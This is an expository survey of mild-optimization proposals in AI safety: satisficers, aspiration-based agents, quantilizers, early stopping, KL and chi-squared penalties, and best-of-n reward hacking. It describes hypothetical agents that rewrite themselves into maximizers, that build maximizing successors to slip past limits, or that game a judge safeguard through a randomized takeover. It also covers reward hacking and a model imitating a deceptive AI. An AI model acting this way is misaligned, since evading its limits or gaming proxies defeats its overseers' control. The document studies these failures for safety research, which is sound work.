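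Herbert Simon brought the term "satisficing" into economics in 1956. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas 2023) describes Simon's satisficing agent as one that goes through the available alternatives until it finds one with a return above its aspiration level. Simon was writing about creatures that lack the information and computing power to find the best option. Someone selling a house may take the first offer over $300,000 because they can't wait for every possible buyer, but they would still be glad of $400,000. The limit is on the search and exists because searching is hard, so an agent that finds searching easy needs some other reason to keep the limit.

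### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Armstrong, who later proved the theorem about planners and rewards with Mindermann, argued that a satisficer able to change its own program might not remain one. The argument concerns the expected-utility satisficer. It starts from the fact that a maximizer of U always takes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer with the same beliefs sometimes takes a different one. So, leaving aside cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer,

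E[U, if the agent is a maximizer] ≥ E[U, if the agent is a satisficer]

Suppose the satisficer has found a strategy that reaches its target. It could carry out the strategy, or it could turn itself into a maximizer. The maximizer will do at least as well, so this plan also reaches the target. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting itself is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that, unless programmers ban every version of this trick, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

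The weak step is the one about ease, because an expected-utility satisficer doesn't rank the plans that reach its target and so has no reason to prefer an easy one. Ease matters only if it affects which plans the agent considers first. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that a satisficer's choice depends on the order in which it considers its options, and that Armstrong's conclusion follows if easy options come first and rewriting is easy. If the workshop agent thinks of the mechanic before it thinks of editing its own program, it hires the mechanic. The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, which is weaker than the title's claim that it wants to.

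Another commenter asked why an agent with a high enough expected utility wouldn't stay as it was. The reply was that becoming a maximizer is enough by itself to meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not be. If being a satisficer were always enough, the agent could do nothing forever and still meet its target. That is a fair answer for an agent that still has to act, but it doesn't explain why the agent should rewrite itself rather than make some paperclips.

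### The game show

A commenter, BruceyB, then described a case in which rewriting is the only plan that works. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 expected paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 paperclips, but she gets 10 if she turns them down.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss she will take the 9, because 9 is enough. As a satisficer, she therefore expects

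½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

As a maximizer she would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so she would expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second figure reaches her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the show starts.

The example works only for targets above 8.5 and no higher than 9. Sally already meets a lower target, and even a maximizer would miss a higher one. She also doesn't need to become a maximizer in general. If she could bind herself to refuse the first prize, her expected total would be 9. She falls short because she applies her target again after the toss, when 9 paperclips are guaranteed.

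Someone else in the thread noted that this depends on Sally's decision theory. An agent that follows updateless decision theory settles on a whole strategy in advance and keeps to it whatever it learns, so it would plan to refuse the 9 from the start, without rewriting anything. Armstrong added the game show to the post and concluded from this reply that a satisficer of this kind would already behave like a maximizer in many situations, and that one with limited computing power might turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out every strategy beforehand.

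"Many situations" seems too strong. As another commenter replied, when several strategies reach the target, the agent can still choose among them by whatever rule it used before. On the game show only one strategy reaches 9, but in the workshop, with a target of 95, both the mechanic and the factories are good enough, so the agent doesn't have to choose the factories. A satisficer has to act like a maximizer when its target is close to the best result available, so a modest target makes the problem rarer.

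In Sally's place, the capped-utility maximizer would have no reason to rewrite itself. Its utility is capped at 9, so a tenth paperclip adds nothing, and its expected utility is 8.5 whichever prize it takes.

### Replies that try to repair the satisficer

The most persistent objection in the thread was that Armstrong had described the agent's goal wrongly. The commenter argued that if an agent is content with 9 paperclips, its utility function should stop rising at 9. On this view, leaving out the contentment is like describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible but lives under laws he can switch off, and who would therefore switch them off.

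Armstrong answered that an agent with that utility function is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Satisficers tend to become maximizers on one definition and already are maximizers on the other, so the dispute was only over what "satisficer" means. But the two agents are dangerous in different ways. The commenter's change removes Sally's motive for rewriting herself and brings back the motive for endless checking.

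A different proposal was to make the agent care about staying satisfied. An expected-utility satisficer could take either 20 paperclips for sure or a 90% chance of an astronomical number, because both options are above its threshold. One commenter thought it would prefer the sure 20, since the gamble might leave it with none. If designers add a rule that its expected utility must never later fall below the threshold, the agent can obey by blinding itself or switching itself off once it has reached the threshold, because its expectations can't fall if it never learns anything new.

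Another suggestion was to give the agent several targets, since maximizing one quantity could ruin its chances of meeting the others. The reply was that several targets reduce to one. If the agent wants E[U₁] above N₁ and E[U₂] above N₂, it can require the expected value of the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ to be above zero.

This reduction is not exact. Suppose an agent has a target of one paperclip and one staple, and a coin toss brings three paperclips and no staples on heads, and three staples and no paperclips on tails. The agent expects 1.5 of each, which meets both targets. But either result leaves it one short on one target, so the combined score averages −1 and the merged agent rejects the toss. Several targets can therefore do something a single target can't, which is stop an agent from handing over to a pure paperclip maximizer that would leave no wire for staples. They don't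 stop it from handing over to a maximizer of some mixture of the two.

### What the limit fails to cover

An agent can also build another system without changing its own program. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the more likely danger, because a simple way to reach a target is often to make a "minion" that gathers as many resources as it can, and the minion may carry on after its maker is satisfied.

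The workshop example shows how the limit fails. Suppose the satisficing agent's list also includes a plan to install a program that maximizes paperclips and give it control of the workshop. That program would build the factories, so the plan has an expected yield of 500,000, far above the threshold of 95. If the agent considers this plan first, it accepts it, exactly as its rule requires. The rule governs how the agent chooses from its list, but not how the installed program chooses, and that program maximizes.

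Arbital calls a way of choosing reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it is happy to keep using it, or to build another agent that does. It is reflectively stable if the agent would not also be happy to build agents that choose in some other way. According to Arbital, satisficing is consistent but not stable. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) argues that it is not even consistent, because in some situations a satisficer would rather become a maximizer. Sally is an example. Arbital's description fits ordinary situations, where several plans are good enough, while Armstrong's fits situations where an agent would miss its target by staying a satisficer.

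A satisficer can introduce stronger optimization without rewriting itself. Arbital points out that a thermostat already forces one part of the world towards a particular state, and an agent may install many devices that fall between a thermostat and a full maximizer. The same can happen within the agent's own reasoning, where it is often just as easy to write "take the highest-ranked option" as "take any high-ranked option", and a satisficer would accept either. Arbital allows one exception, for an agent whose every step runs on fixed, known procedures and which builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator, but few useful agents would qualify.

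Banning maximizers is hard because the ban has to cover copies, contractors and programs that are almost maximizers. It also has to cover things that aren't maximizers, such as a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, which one commenter called insanely dangerous. A better rule might let the agent build only agents as mild as itself, but it would then need a way to measure mildness in other agents and in whatever those agents build.

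### Which good-enough plan?

The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to make the least effort it can or disturb as little as possible, though many people picture it that way. Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, explains that many kinds of pathological behaviour are compatible with reaching a threshold, and that designers who want modest behaviour have to specify it. For example, a plan to make ten paperclips and a plan to make ten paperclips and kill everyone can both meet the threshold. As a commenter pointed out, the agent may choose whichever plan its search finds first.

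To predict what a satisficer will do, one needs to know its utility function, its threshold and the order in which it considers plans. Another commenter listed all three and suggested ordering the plans by effort and side effects. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would then try the curtains early on. It would consider launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and would almost certainly never get as far as destroying the sun.

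Such an agent accepts the plan with the smallest side effects among those that reach the threshold. In symbols, if n(x) measures the effort and side effects of plan x, it solves

minimize n(x), subject to u(x) ≥ u₀

The threshold removes the pressure to push u higher, but the agent now pushes n as low as it can, so any flaw in the definition of n matters, as it did with impact penalties. The commenter recognized this as a second optimization problem and proposed an order in which n increases only roughly. That search takes less computation and puts less pressure on n, but a bad plan sometimes comes up early.

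Even a good search order may not help when the threshold is hard to reach. If somebody is trying to destroy the workshop's paperclips and all the gentle plans fall short of 95, the agent continues down the list until it reaches a drastic one. Armstrong's remedy was to make the threshold depend on how hard it is to reach. Designers of satisficers consider what is feasible before they choose a number, and Armstrong wanted the agent to do the same, so that it would give up rather than fight. It should do little to help another agent that maximizes the same goal or to resist one that minimizes it.

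Armstrong tried to build such an agent in *Creating a satisficer* (2015), without listing everything that people care about. One agent, the designer, builds the satisficer and wants to raise the satisficer's utility u and lower some other quantity v. A second agent, the judge, mainly wants to raise v and can veto the design. The designer won't build anything that raises v by much, and the judge will veto anything that lowers it by much. Since the designer doesn't know what v is, its safest option is to build a satisficer that leaves nearly everything roughly unchanged.

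A commenter pointed out that the satisficer could get around this safeguard. It could pick a v at random and let an agent take over the world to either maximize or minimize it, with the odds set so that the expected value of almost every v stays the same. The takeover would almost certainly be a disaster for people, but the judge would have no reason to veto it, because the safeguard limited only the average, which can be moderate even when both outcomes are extreme.

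### Aiming at a target instead of passing a threshold

An expected-utility satisficer is free to replace itself with a maximizer because no result is too high for it. In a 2017 post, Armstrong considers an agent that also has an upper bound: it wants the expected value of its utility function U to lie between two numbers. In general, it won't turn itself into a maximizer of U, because that might take it over the upper bound. But Armstrong notes that it could turn itself into a maximizer of something else, such as a function that equals 1 when U is in the permitted range and 0 otherwise. That maximizer would have good reason to check endlessly that U was in the range.

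SatisfIA, a research project with about 15 volunteers led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has turned a similar idea into working algorithms. Its agents have "aspirations", which are target values or ranges for measurable quantities and don't assume that more is better. For example, an AI that managed the climate might aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's economic output. A satisficer has an objective to increase and stops partway, whereas an aspiration-based agent has no such objective. The team hopes this will avoid the problem described by Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once an agent strongly optimizes it.

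The simplest version of the task is to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. In *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024) begin with a method that achieves this but that nobody should use. The agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach. It then tosses a coin to decide whether to maximize or minimize the quantity for the rest of the task, with the coin weighted so that the expected total equals the given number. An agent that had to restore the earlier climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

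Their own algorithm avoids this by passing the target down from step to step. At each step, the agent knows the lowest and highest totals it could still expect after each action. It then does the following:

1. It gives each action a target of its own, as close to the current target as that action's range allows.
2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and one whose target is no lower.
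3. It chooses between them at random, with odds that make their average equal the current target.
4. It carries out the action and observes the new situation.
5. It sets a new target at the same relative position in the new situation's range as the action's target had in the action's range.

The post illustrates this with a household robot that goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of arriving in time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples.

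| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot considers staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples. The average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If it considers staying at home and taking the bus, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus can meet the target alone. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. If the bus is late, the new target is zero. The average is again 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5.

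Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that this always works if the robot's model of the world is correct, the target is within reach at the start, and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the end of the task and uses two facts. First, the odds in step 3 make the average of the two actions' targets equal the current target. Second, the rescaling in step 5 also preserves the average, because an action's lowest and highest totals are averages over the situations it may lead to. For example, if the target in each situation is a quarter of the way up that situation's range, the average of those targets is a quarter of the way up the action's range.

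### Spending the freedom on safety

The guarantee covers only the average. On the walking plan, the robot brings home three apples five times out of six and none otherwise, for a variance of 1.25. On the bus plan, it brings home none a third of the time, three half the time and six a sixth of the time, for a variance of 4.25. Neither variance matters much to a household that shops every week. It eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so if it has x apples left, it sets the next target at 21 + (5 − x), and misses even out over time. A climate manager would have no such series of weeks in which to make up for a miss.

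In the workshop example, a paperclip agent with a target of exactly 100 expected paperclips can hire the mechanic about 35% of the time and otherwise run the machine, since 0.35 × 118.8 + 0.65 × 90 is about 100. It can also build the factories with a probability of 1 in 5,000 and otherwise do nothing, since 500,000 / 5,000 = 100. Both strategies are consistent with the theorem. Whether the agent is safe depends on which pair of actions it considers in step 2, which the algorithm doesn't specify.

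The designers see this freedom as the main advantage. A maximizer usually has only one or a few best plans, while an agent with a target has many ways to reach it and can use other criteria to choose among them. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once and propose some of these criteria. The target becomes a region rather than a number. For instance, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

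With several quantities, the set of reachable averages has a complicated shape, so the method replaces it with a simple one. For two quantities, the agent finds three reference policies whose expected totals form a triangle around some point in the target region, and then tracks only the triangle. At each step it picks one action from all those available, by any criterion. It then adds a few actions that pull the average back towards the target, and gives the first action as much probability as the target allows.

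One criterion for the free choice is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. If the agent could steer towards any of eight equally predictable endings, the potential is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and with only two endings it is 1 bit. An agent that avoids high potential stays out of situations where a failure could have large effects. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default way of acting, such as one learned from watching people do similar work.

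Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these scores, because that would bring extreme optimization back through the safety criteria. They suggest making actions with worse scores less likely rather than allowing only the best. Some randomness may help by itself, because an action picked at random is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

Targets can also be probabilities. A designer could ask for at least a 95% chance of success and at most a 0.1% chance of some accident. The agent then has no need to pursue the last few per cent of certainty, which directly addresses the certainty argument. But the designer has to specify the accidents and set the limit on their probability low enough, since a limit of 0.1% would still allow a 1-in-5,000 chance of building the factories.

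### What the designers have proved and tested

The guarantee for several quantities is also a theorem, and it too assumes a correct model. The time needed to prepare for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, except for the search for reference policies, for which Dima and colleagues could not prove a time limit. In their trials on randomly generated tasks, the number of attempts this search needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

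Learning was harder than planning. Dumas, an intern on the project, tested agents that had to estimate their ranges by trial and error. The results were promising on simple problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among levers with noisy payouts, but poor in some of the small grid worlds. Early in training, the agents underestimated future reward. An agent would conclude that its target was hard to reach, pick the most rewarding actions at the start of each episode, as a maximizer would, and overshoot. Later in training, it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode.

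Dumas's explanation is that a maximizer only needs its estimates to rank its options correctly, but an agent with a target uses them to calculate probabilities and new targets, so they must be accurate. Training the upper and lower estimates separately helped but took a long time. After 100,000 steps, the behaviour of the agents used for these estimates had stabilised, but the estimates were still too low. After a million steps, the full method did as well as a cruder one that just subtracts each reward from the remaining target, though it still did badly in an empty grid world. These were small experiments from a two-month internship, and Dima and colleagues report that later preliminary tests with a single quantity suggest learning is workable.

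An agent with a target of 100 expected paperclips can't hand the workshop outright to a paperclip maximizer, because that would overshoot the target. This is an improvement on the satisficer, but the agent can still delegate. It could hand the workshop over with a small probability, or build an agent that goes to great lengths to keep the total at 100. The theorems guarantee the expected total but don't restrict what the agent builds to achieve it. Any such restriction has to come from the safety criteria, and nobody has proved that a low disordering potential, or any other score on the list, makes a capable agent safe.

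Heitzig's later work gives the agent an objective again. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI should try to increase people's power, meaning how many different goals a person could achieve if they wanted to. With the parameter values they suggest, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, and one who can only choose between two coin tosses with four different results has none. The AI doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. The objective strongly favours protecting people who have little power, and gains for people who already have a lot count for less and less.

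This time the agent does prefer more to less, and the protection against extremes lies partly in its search. It chooses actions at random, favouring better ones. Its scores are always negative, and the probability of an action is proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's score and β sets how strongly the agent favours good scores. Between actions that score −1 and −2, an agent with β = 2 picks the better one four times as often. With β = 20 it does so about a million times as often, which is hard to distinguish from maximizing. Heitzig and Potham require β to be finite, but it can still be large.

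## Does a weaker search make a badly chosen goal safe?

The enchanted broomstick floods the workshop because its utility function includes no penalty for flooding. Most utility functions leave something out, and designers rarely know what. They can keep looking for the missing terms, or they can leave the function alone and weaken the agent's search. The argument for a weaker search is that a plan can score very high either by being very good or by exploiting an error in the score, and a harder search finds more plans of both kinds.

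### Goodhart's law

Students who know a subject tend to do well in its exams, so exam scores are a fair measure of knowledge. But when a lot depends on the scores, some students cheat, and the scores stop tracking what students know. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce the law.

Suppose a student has ten free hours. An hour of study adds one unit of knowledge and one exam point, while an hour spent on exam tricks adds two points and no knowledge. The student starts with an empty timetable and always changes it in the direction that raises the score fastest, which means adding two hours of tricks for every hour of study. Score and knowledge both rise until the ten hours are full, with 3.3 hours of study, 6.7 hours of tricks and a score of 16.7. After that, the score can rise only if tricks replace study. It reaches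 20 when all ten hours go to tricks, which leaves the student with no knowledge.

The exam was equally flawed throughout, but it did no damage until the student pushed the score past 16.7. AI researchers call such a score a proxy for the true objective, and they call the later decline over-optimization or reward hacking.

### How a quantilizer chooses

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a weaker search that comes with a proof. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a way to make satisficing precise. A quantilizer needs a utility function U, a fraction q, and a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability and which the designers trust. D might describe how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantilizer then does the following:

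1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, it collects actions until their total probability under D is q. If the last one doesn't fit completely, it counts only the part that does.
3. It picks one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it counted.

Suppose the workshop's human manager would run the machine 60% of the time, hire the mechanic 39.9% of the time, and build factories 0.1% of the time. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips, with no cap.

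| q | Run | Mechanic | Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 79.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 1% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At q = 100%, the agent imitates the manager. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the manager might take.

### The guarantee

Let C(a) be the harm that action a does and that U leaves out. Nobody has to know what C is, but it must never be negative. Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's:

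E_Q[C] ≤ (1/q) × E_D[C]

A quantilizer never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as D does, because step 3 only divides the counted probabilities by q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. Since C(a) isn't negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality, and adding up over all actions gives the result.

For example, let C be 1 for actions that cause a disaster and 0 for all others, so that expected cost is the probability of disaster. If the manager would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. This is true even if the disastrous action has the highest score.

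Taylor also showed that no other rule does better on these terms. Suppose a rule picks some action t times as often as D does. An adversary who could choose where the hidden harm lies would put it all on that action, making the expected harm t times what it is under D. To keep the expected harm low, a rule therefore has to limit t for every action. Under that limit, a rule gets the most utility by giving the best actions t times their probability under D until the total reaches 100%, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/t. Arbital similarly describes quantilizing as maximizing against an opponent who can make improbable outcomes very bad.

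The best value of q depends on how much hidden harm the base distribution does. Suppose the manager's actions score anywhere from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and do 0.5 units of hidden harm on average. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q and does at most 0.5/q units of hidden harm on average. With q = 10%, the average score minus hidden harm is at least 95 − 5 = 90. Imitating the manager guarantees only 50 − 0.5 = 49.5. Setting q = 1% also guarantees only 99.5 − 50 = 49.5, because the possible harm has grown to 50.

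### Why the goal needs no cap

A quantilizer can satisfy the guarantee even with an open-ended goal, because the proof makes no assumption about U. A quantilizer uses utility only to rank actions, so every number in the workshop table would stay the same if the factories could yield a trillion paperclips instead of a million.

Capping the goal gives no such guarantee. Suppose the workshop has a fourth plan, which is to clean the machine with a solvent that ends up in the river. This plan has a 99.9% chance of yielding 100 paperclips, and the manager would choose it once in a thousand times instead of building factories. With utility capped at 100 paperclips, this plan scores 99.9 and the mechanic 99, so a maximizer pollutes the river every time. On this list of plans, a quantilizer with q = 10% pollutes it 1% of the time, with or without the cap.

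If both rare plans are on the list, the cap has the advantage of pushing the factories to the bottom of the ranking, where a quantilizer with q = 10% never picks them. But to write the cap, the designer had to know that overproduction was a danger, whereas the guarantee covers harms nobody thought of, provided the manager seldom causes them.

### Where the guarantee gives little protection

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If the manager causes a disaster one time in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 1% might always cause one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers getting the distribution from a language model by prompting it to write as a good person describing how to do the task. The model might instead imitate somebody who wrongly believes they are good. If developers draw many samples to find an unusually capable plan, the model might even produce one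 by imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a human expert. A commenter on the post thought such dangers in the training data mattered more than the statistical trade-off between safety and performance.

The number of decisions matters too. Suppose that building the factories takes six monthly decisions, from taking a small loan to signing the contracts, and that each month the manager has a one-in-ten chance of taking the next step. The manager then has a one-in-a-million chance of building them. If the next step always ranks highest, an agent that quantilizes separately each month with q = 10% always takes it, so it is certain to build the factories.

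In general, each choice can multiply the probability of what follows by 1/q, so n choices can multiply the probability of a whole course of action by (1/q)ⁿ. Even an agent that keeps the better half of its options at each step can make a course of action a million times as likely after 20 steps. Choosing once among complete six-month plans avoids this compounding and keeps the probability of the factories to at most one in 100,000.

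Choosing among complete plans can be computationally feasible, even though there are far more of them than single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for decision problems with a finite number of situations and an unknown penalty added to the reward. The algorithm chooses a whole policy, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as with ordinary optimization. The designers still need a trusted distribution of complete policies, which may be hard to get for a task like running a factory for ten years, because people have seldom demonstrated a complete policy for it.

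Limiting unusual plans also limits unusually good ones. If a person would hit on a particular cancer cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most once in ten million. The same limit applies to a disaster of the same rarity. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing makes a language model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since finding an answer in the top 1% takes about 100 samples. A commenter replied that quantilizing should be compared with other ways of getting strong performance, such as maximizing, rather than with the unmodified language model. That seems right for tasks where the best of a person's hundred attempts would be good enough.

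Finally, the hidden term has to be a cost, never a benefit. Suppose the manager picks each of two actions half the time, and one has a hidden benefit of a million while the other has a hidden loss of a million. The manager's average hidden cost is zero because the benefit offsets the loss. But if the utility function ranks the harmful action even slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 50% always picks it and loses a million every time.

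Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out whether imitation, quantilizing, or full optimization has the best guarantee. If hidden benefits are limited but hidden losses aren't, quantilizing does. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, imitation or full optimization does, depending on the numbers. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

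Carey also trained agents on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and the agent that maximized this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the pinball result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that the guarantee is a poor guide to which method will work best in practice.

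### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often over-optimization happens in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They generated small decision problems, such as grids and trees, paired each true reward with proxies of varying accuracy, and had the agent optimize the proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

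Their explanation is geometric. The behaviours open to an agent form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in some direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, as the student did when the ten hours were full, it has to move along that face to keep raising the proxy, and doing so may lower the true reward.

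This suggests stopping before the slide. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop, which requires an upper bound on the angle θ between the two rewards. The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. For the student, the angle is about 63 degrees, so the threshold is 2 points per unit of change in the timetable. The score first climbs by 2.24 points per unit, but by only 0.71 once tricks start to replace study. The student therefore stops at that point, with 3.3 units of knowledge.

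That is better than none, but ten hours of study would have given ten. Early stopping prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Early stopping also depends on the angle, so if the proxy is worse than the designers assumed, the agent may stop too late and do as badly as one that never stopped.

### Penalties for straying from a reference model

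Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to earn a high predicted reward. To keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model, they subtract a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model π has moved from a reference model π₀:

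KL = the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the answers a that π gives

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities, while the KL penalty applies to the average logarithm of that ratio. The difference is large for rare events. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution. An agent constrained only to have the same KL divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 38%.

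*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) discusses a stricter alternative, the chi-squared divergence. It uses the average ratio itself, minus 1, so it penalizes making rare answers common much more heavily. The three limits compare as follows at the quantilizer's own level of divergence.

| Limit | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely as before | 0.01% |
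| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 38% |

Penalizing only the rarity of the one action the agent takes also doesn't help. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that maximizes utility adjusted by such a penalty still tends to settle on a single action. Nothing limits the loss if that action is the one with the hidden harm.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail badly when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model without becoming any more useful. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. The reference model then gives an answer with an error above 1,000 about once in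 a billion times. Raising that to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of 0.15. If the model instead makes errors above a million happen once in 100,000 times, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The other 99.999% of its answers stay as they were, so the average real quality of its answers hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. In that case, relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided the value has no upper limit. They then tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of sequences and found mostly light tails. An automated search for high-reward nonsense also found no way to raise the average reward much with little KL divergence. Using the search's best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35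 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence is why earlier experimenters saw quality fall even with reward models like these.

### Over-optimization in a weak search

Heavy tails can also make a quantilizer useless without making it unsafe. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random from everything above a reward threshold. This agent is a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base distribution above the threshold. Suppose half of a language model's answers are good and worth 1, and the other half are bad and worth 0. The reward is this value plus an independent error, which is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

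| Reward threshold | Share of answers that pass (q) | Chance that the chosen answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 89% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 51% |

Mild selection helps a great deal. As the threshold rises further, selection favors large errors more and good answers less, and the chance of a good answer falls back towards 50%. Taylor's guarantee limits the harm in every row, but it doesn't promise any benefit.

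The most common weak search for language models is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. The same kind of bound applies to it as to a quantilizer, even though it always takes the best of its sample. The program can select an answer only if it is in the sample, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's usual probability. The expected harm that the reward doesn't measure is therefore at most n times the reference model's. Best-of-100 can raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1%.

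Performance can still fall as n grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. They proved that, as n increases, the true reward under best-of-n must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on the preferences of an established one, which stood in for true quality. For some of the small models, a quarter of the preferences in the training data were wrong. When the researchers used the small models to choose among as many as 12,600 answers per prompt, true quality rose and then fell in some runs. They avoided the fall with a softer rule, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's reward. A well-chosen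 λ kept quality at its peak. If choosing by reward always lowered true quality, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the reward.

Finding the peak requires some measurements of true quality, for example from a slower and better judge. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. Their argument is strongest for actions whose effects nobody can check before it is too late. Khalaf and colleagues show that calibration can work for ordinary answers. Developers who don't know the breaking point would also still need a way to decide where to put the limit. Taylor's guarantee avoids this problem, but it requires knowing the base distribution's rate of disaster, which is also hard to know.

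Hsu and colleagues adjust the selection to each prompt. The softer rule just described uses exponential weights, and a more cautious rule uses weights proportional to the reward. If two answers have rewards of 0.5 and 1, the proportional rule gives the second twice the weight of the first, while the exponential rule with λ = 10 gives it about 148 times the weight. They find that the exponential rule suits prompts where high rewards are rare, and the proportional rule suits prompts where many answers score near the maximum. A method that estimates the kind of prompt and moves between the two rules did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of models.

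None of these rules removes dangers that the reference model already has. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that first discard answers a safety filter rejects and then keep the answer with the highest reward. These systems return an unsafe answer when the filter mistakenly accepts it and the reward model mistakenly scores it highest. Suppose one in a thousand of the accepted answers is unsafe and unsafe answers score highest. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe answer 9.5% of the time. A limit on amplification would lower that figure, but it can't remove the unsafe answers that got through the filter.

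### Does capping the reward help?

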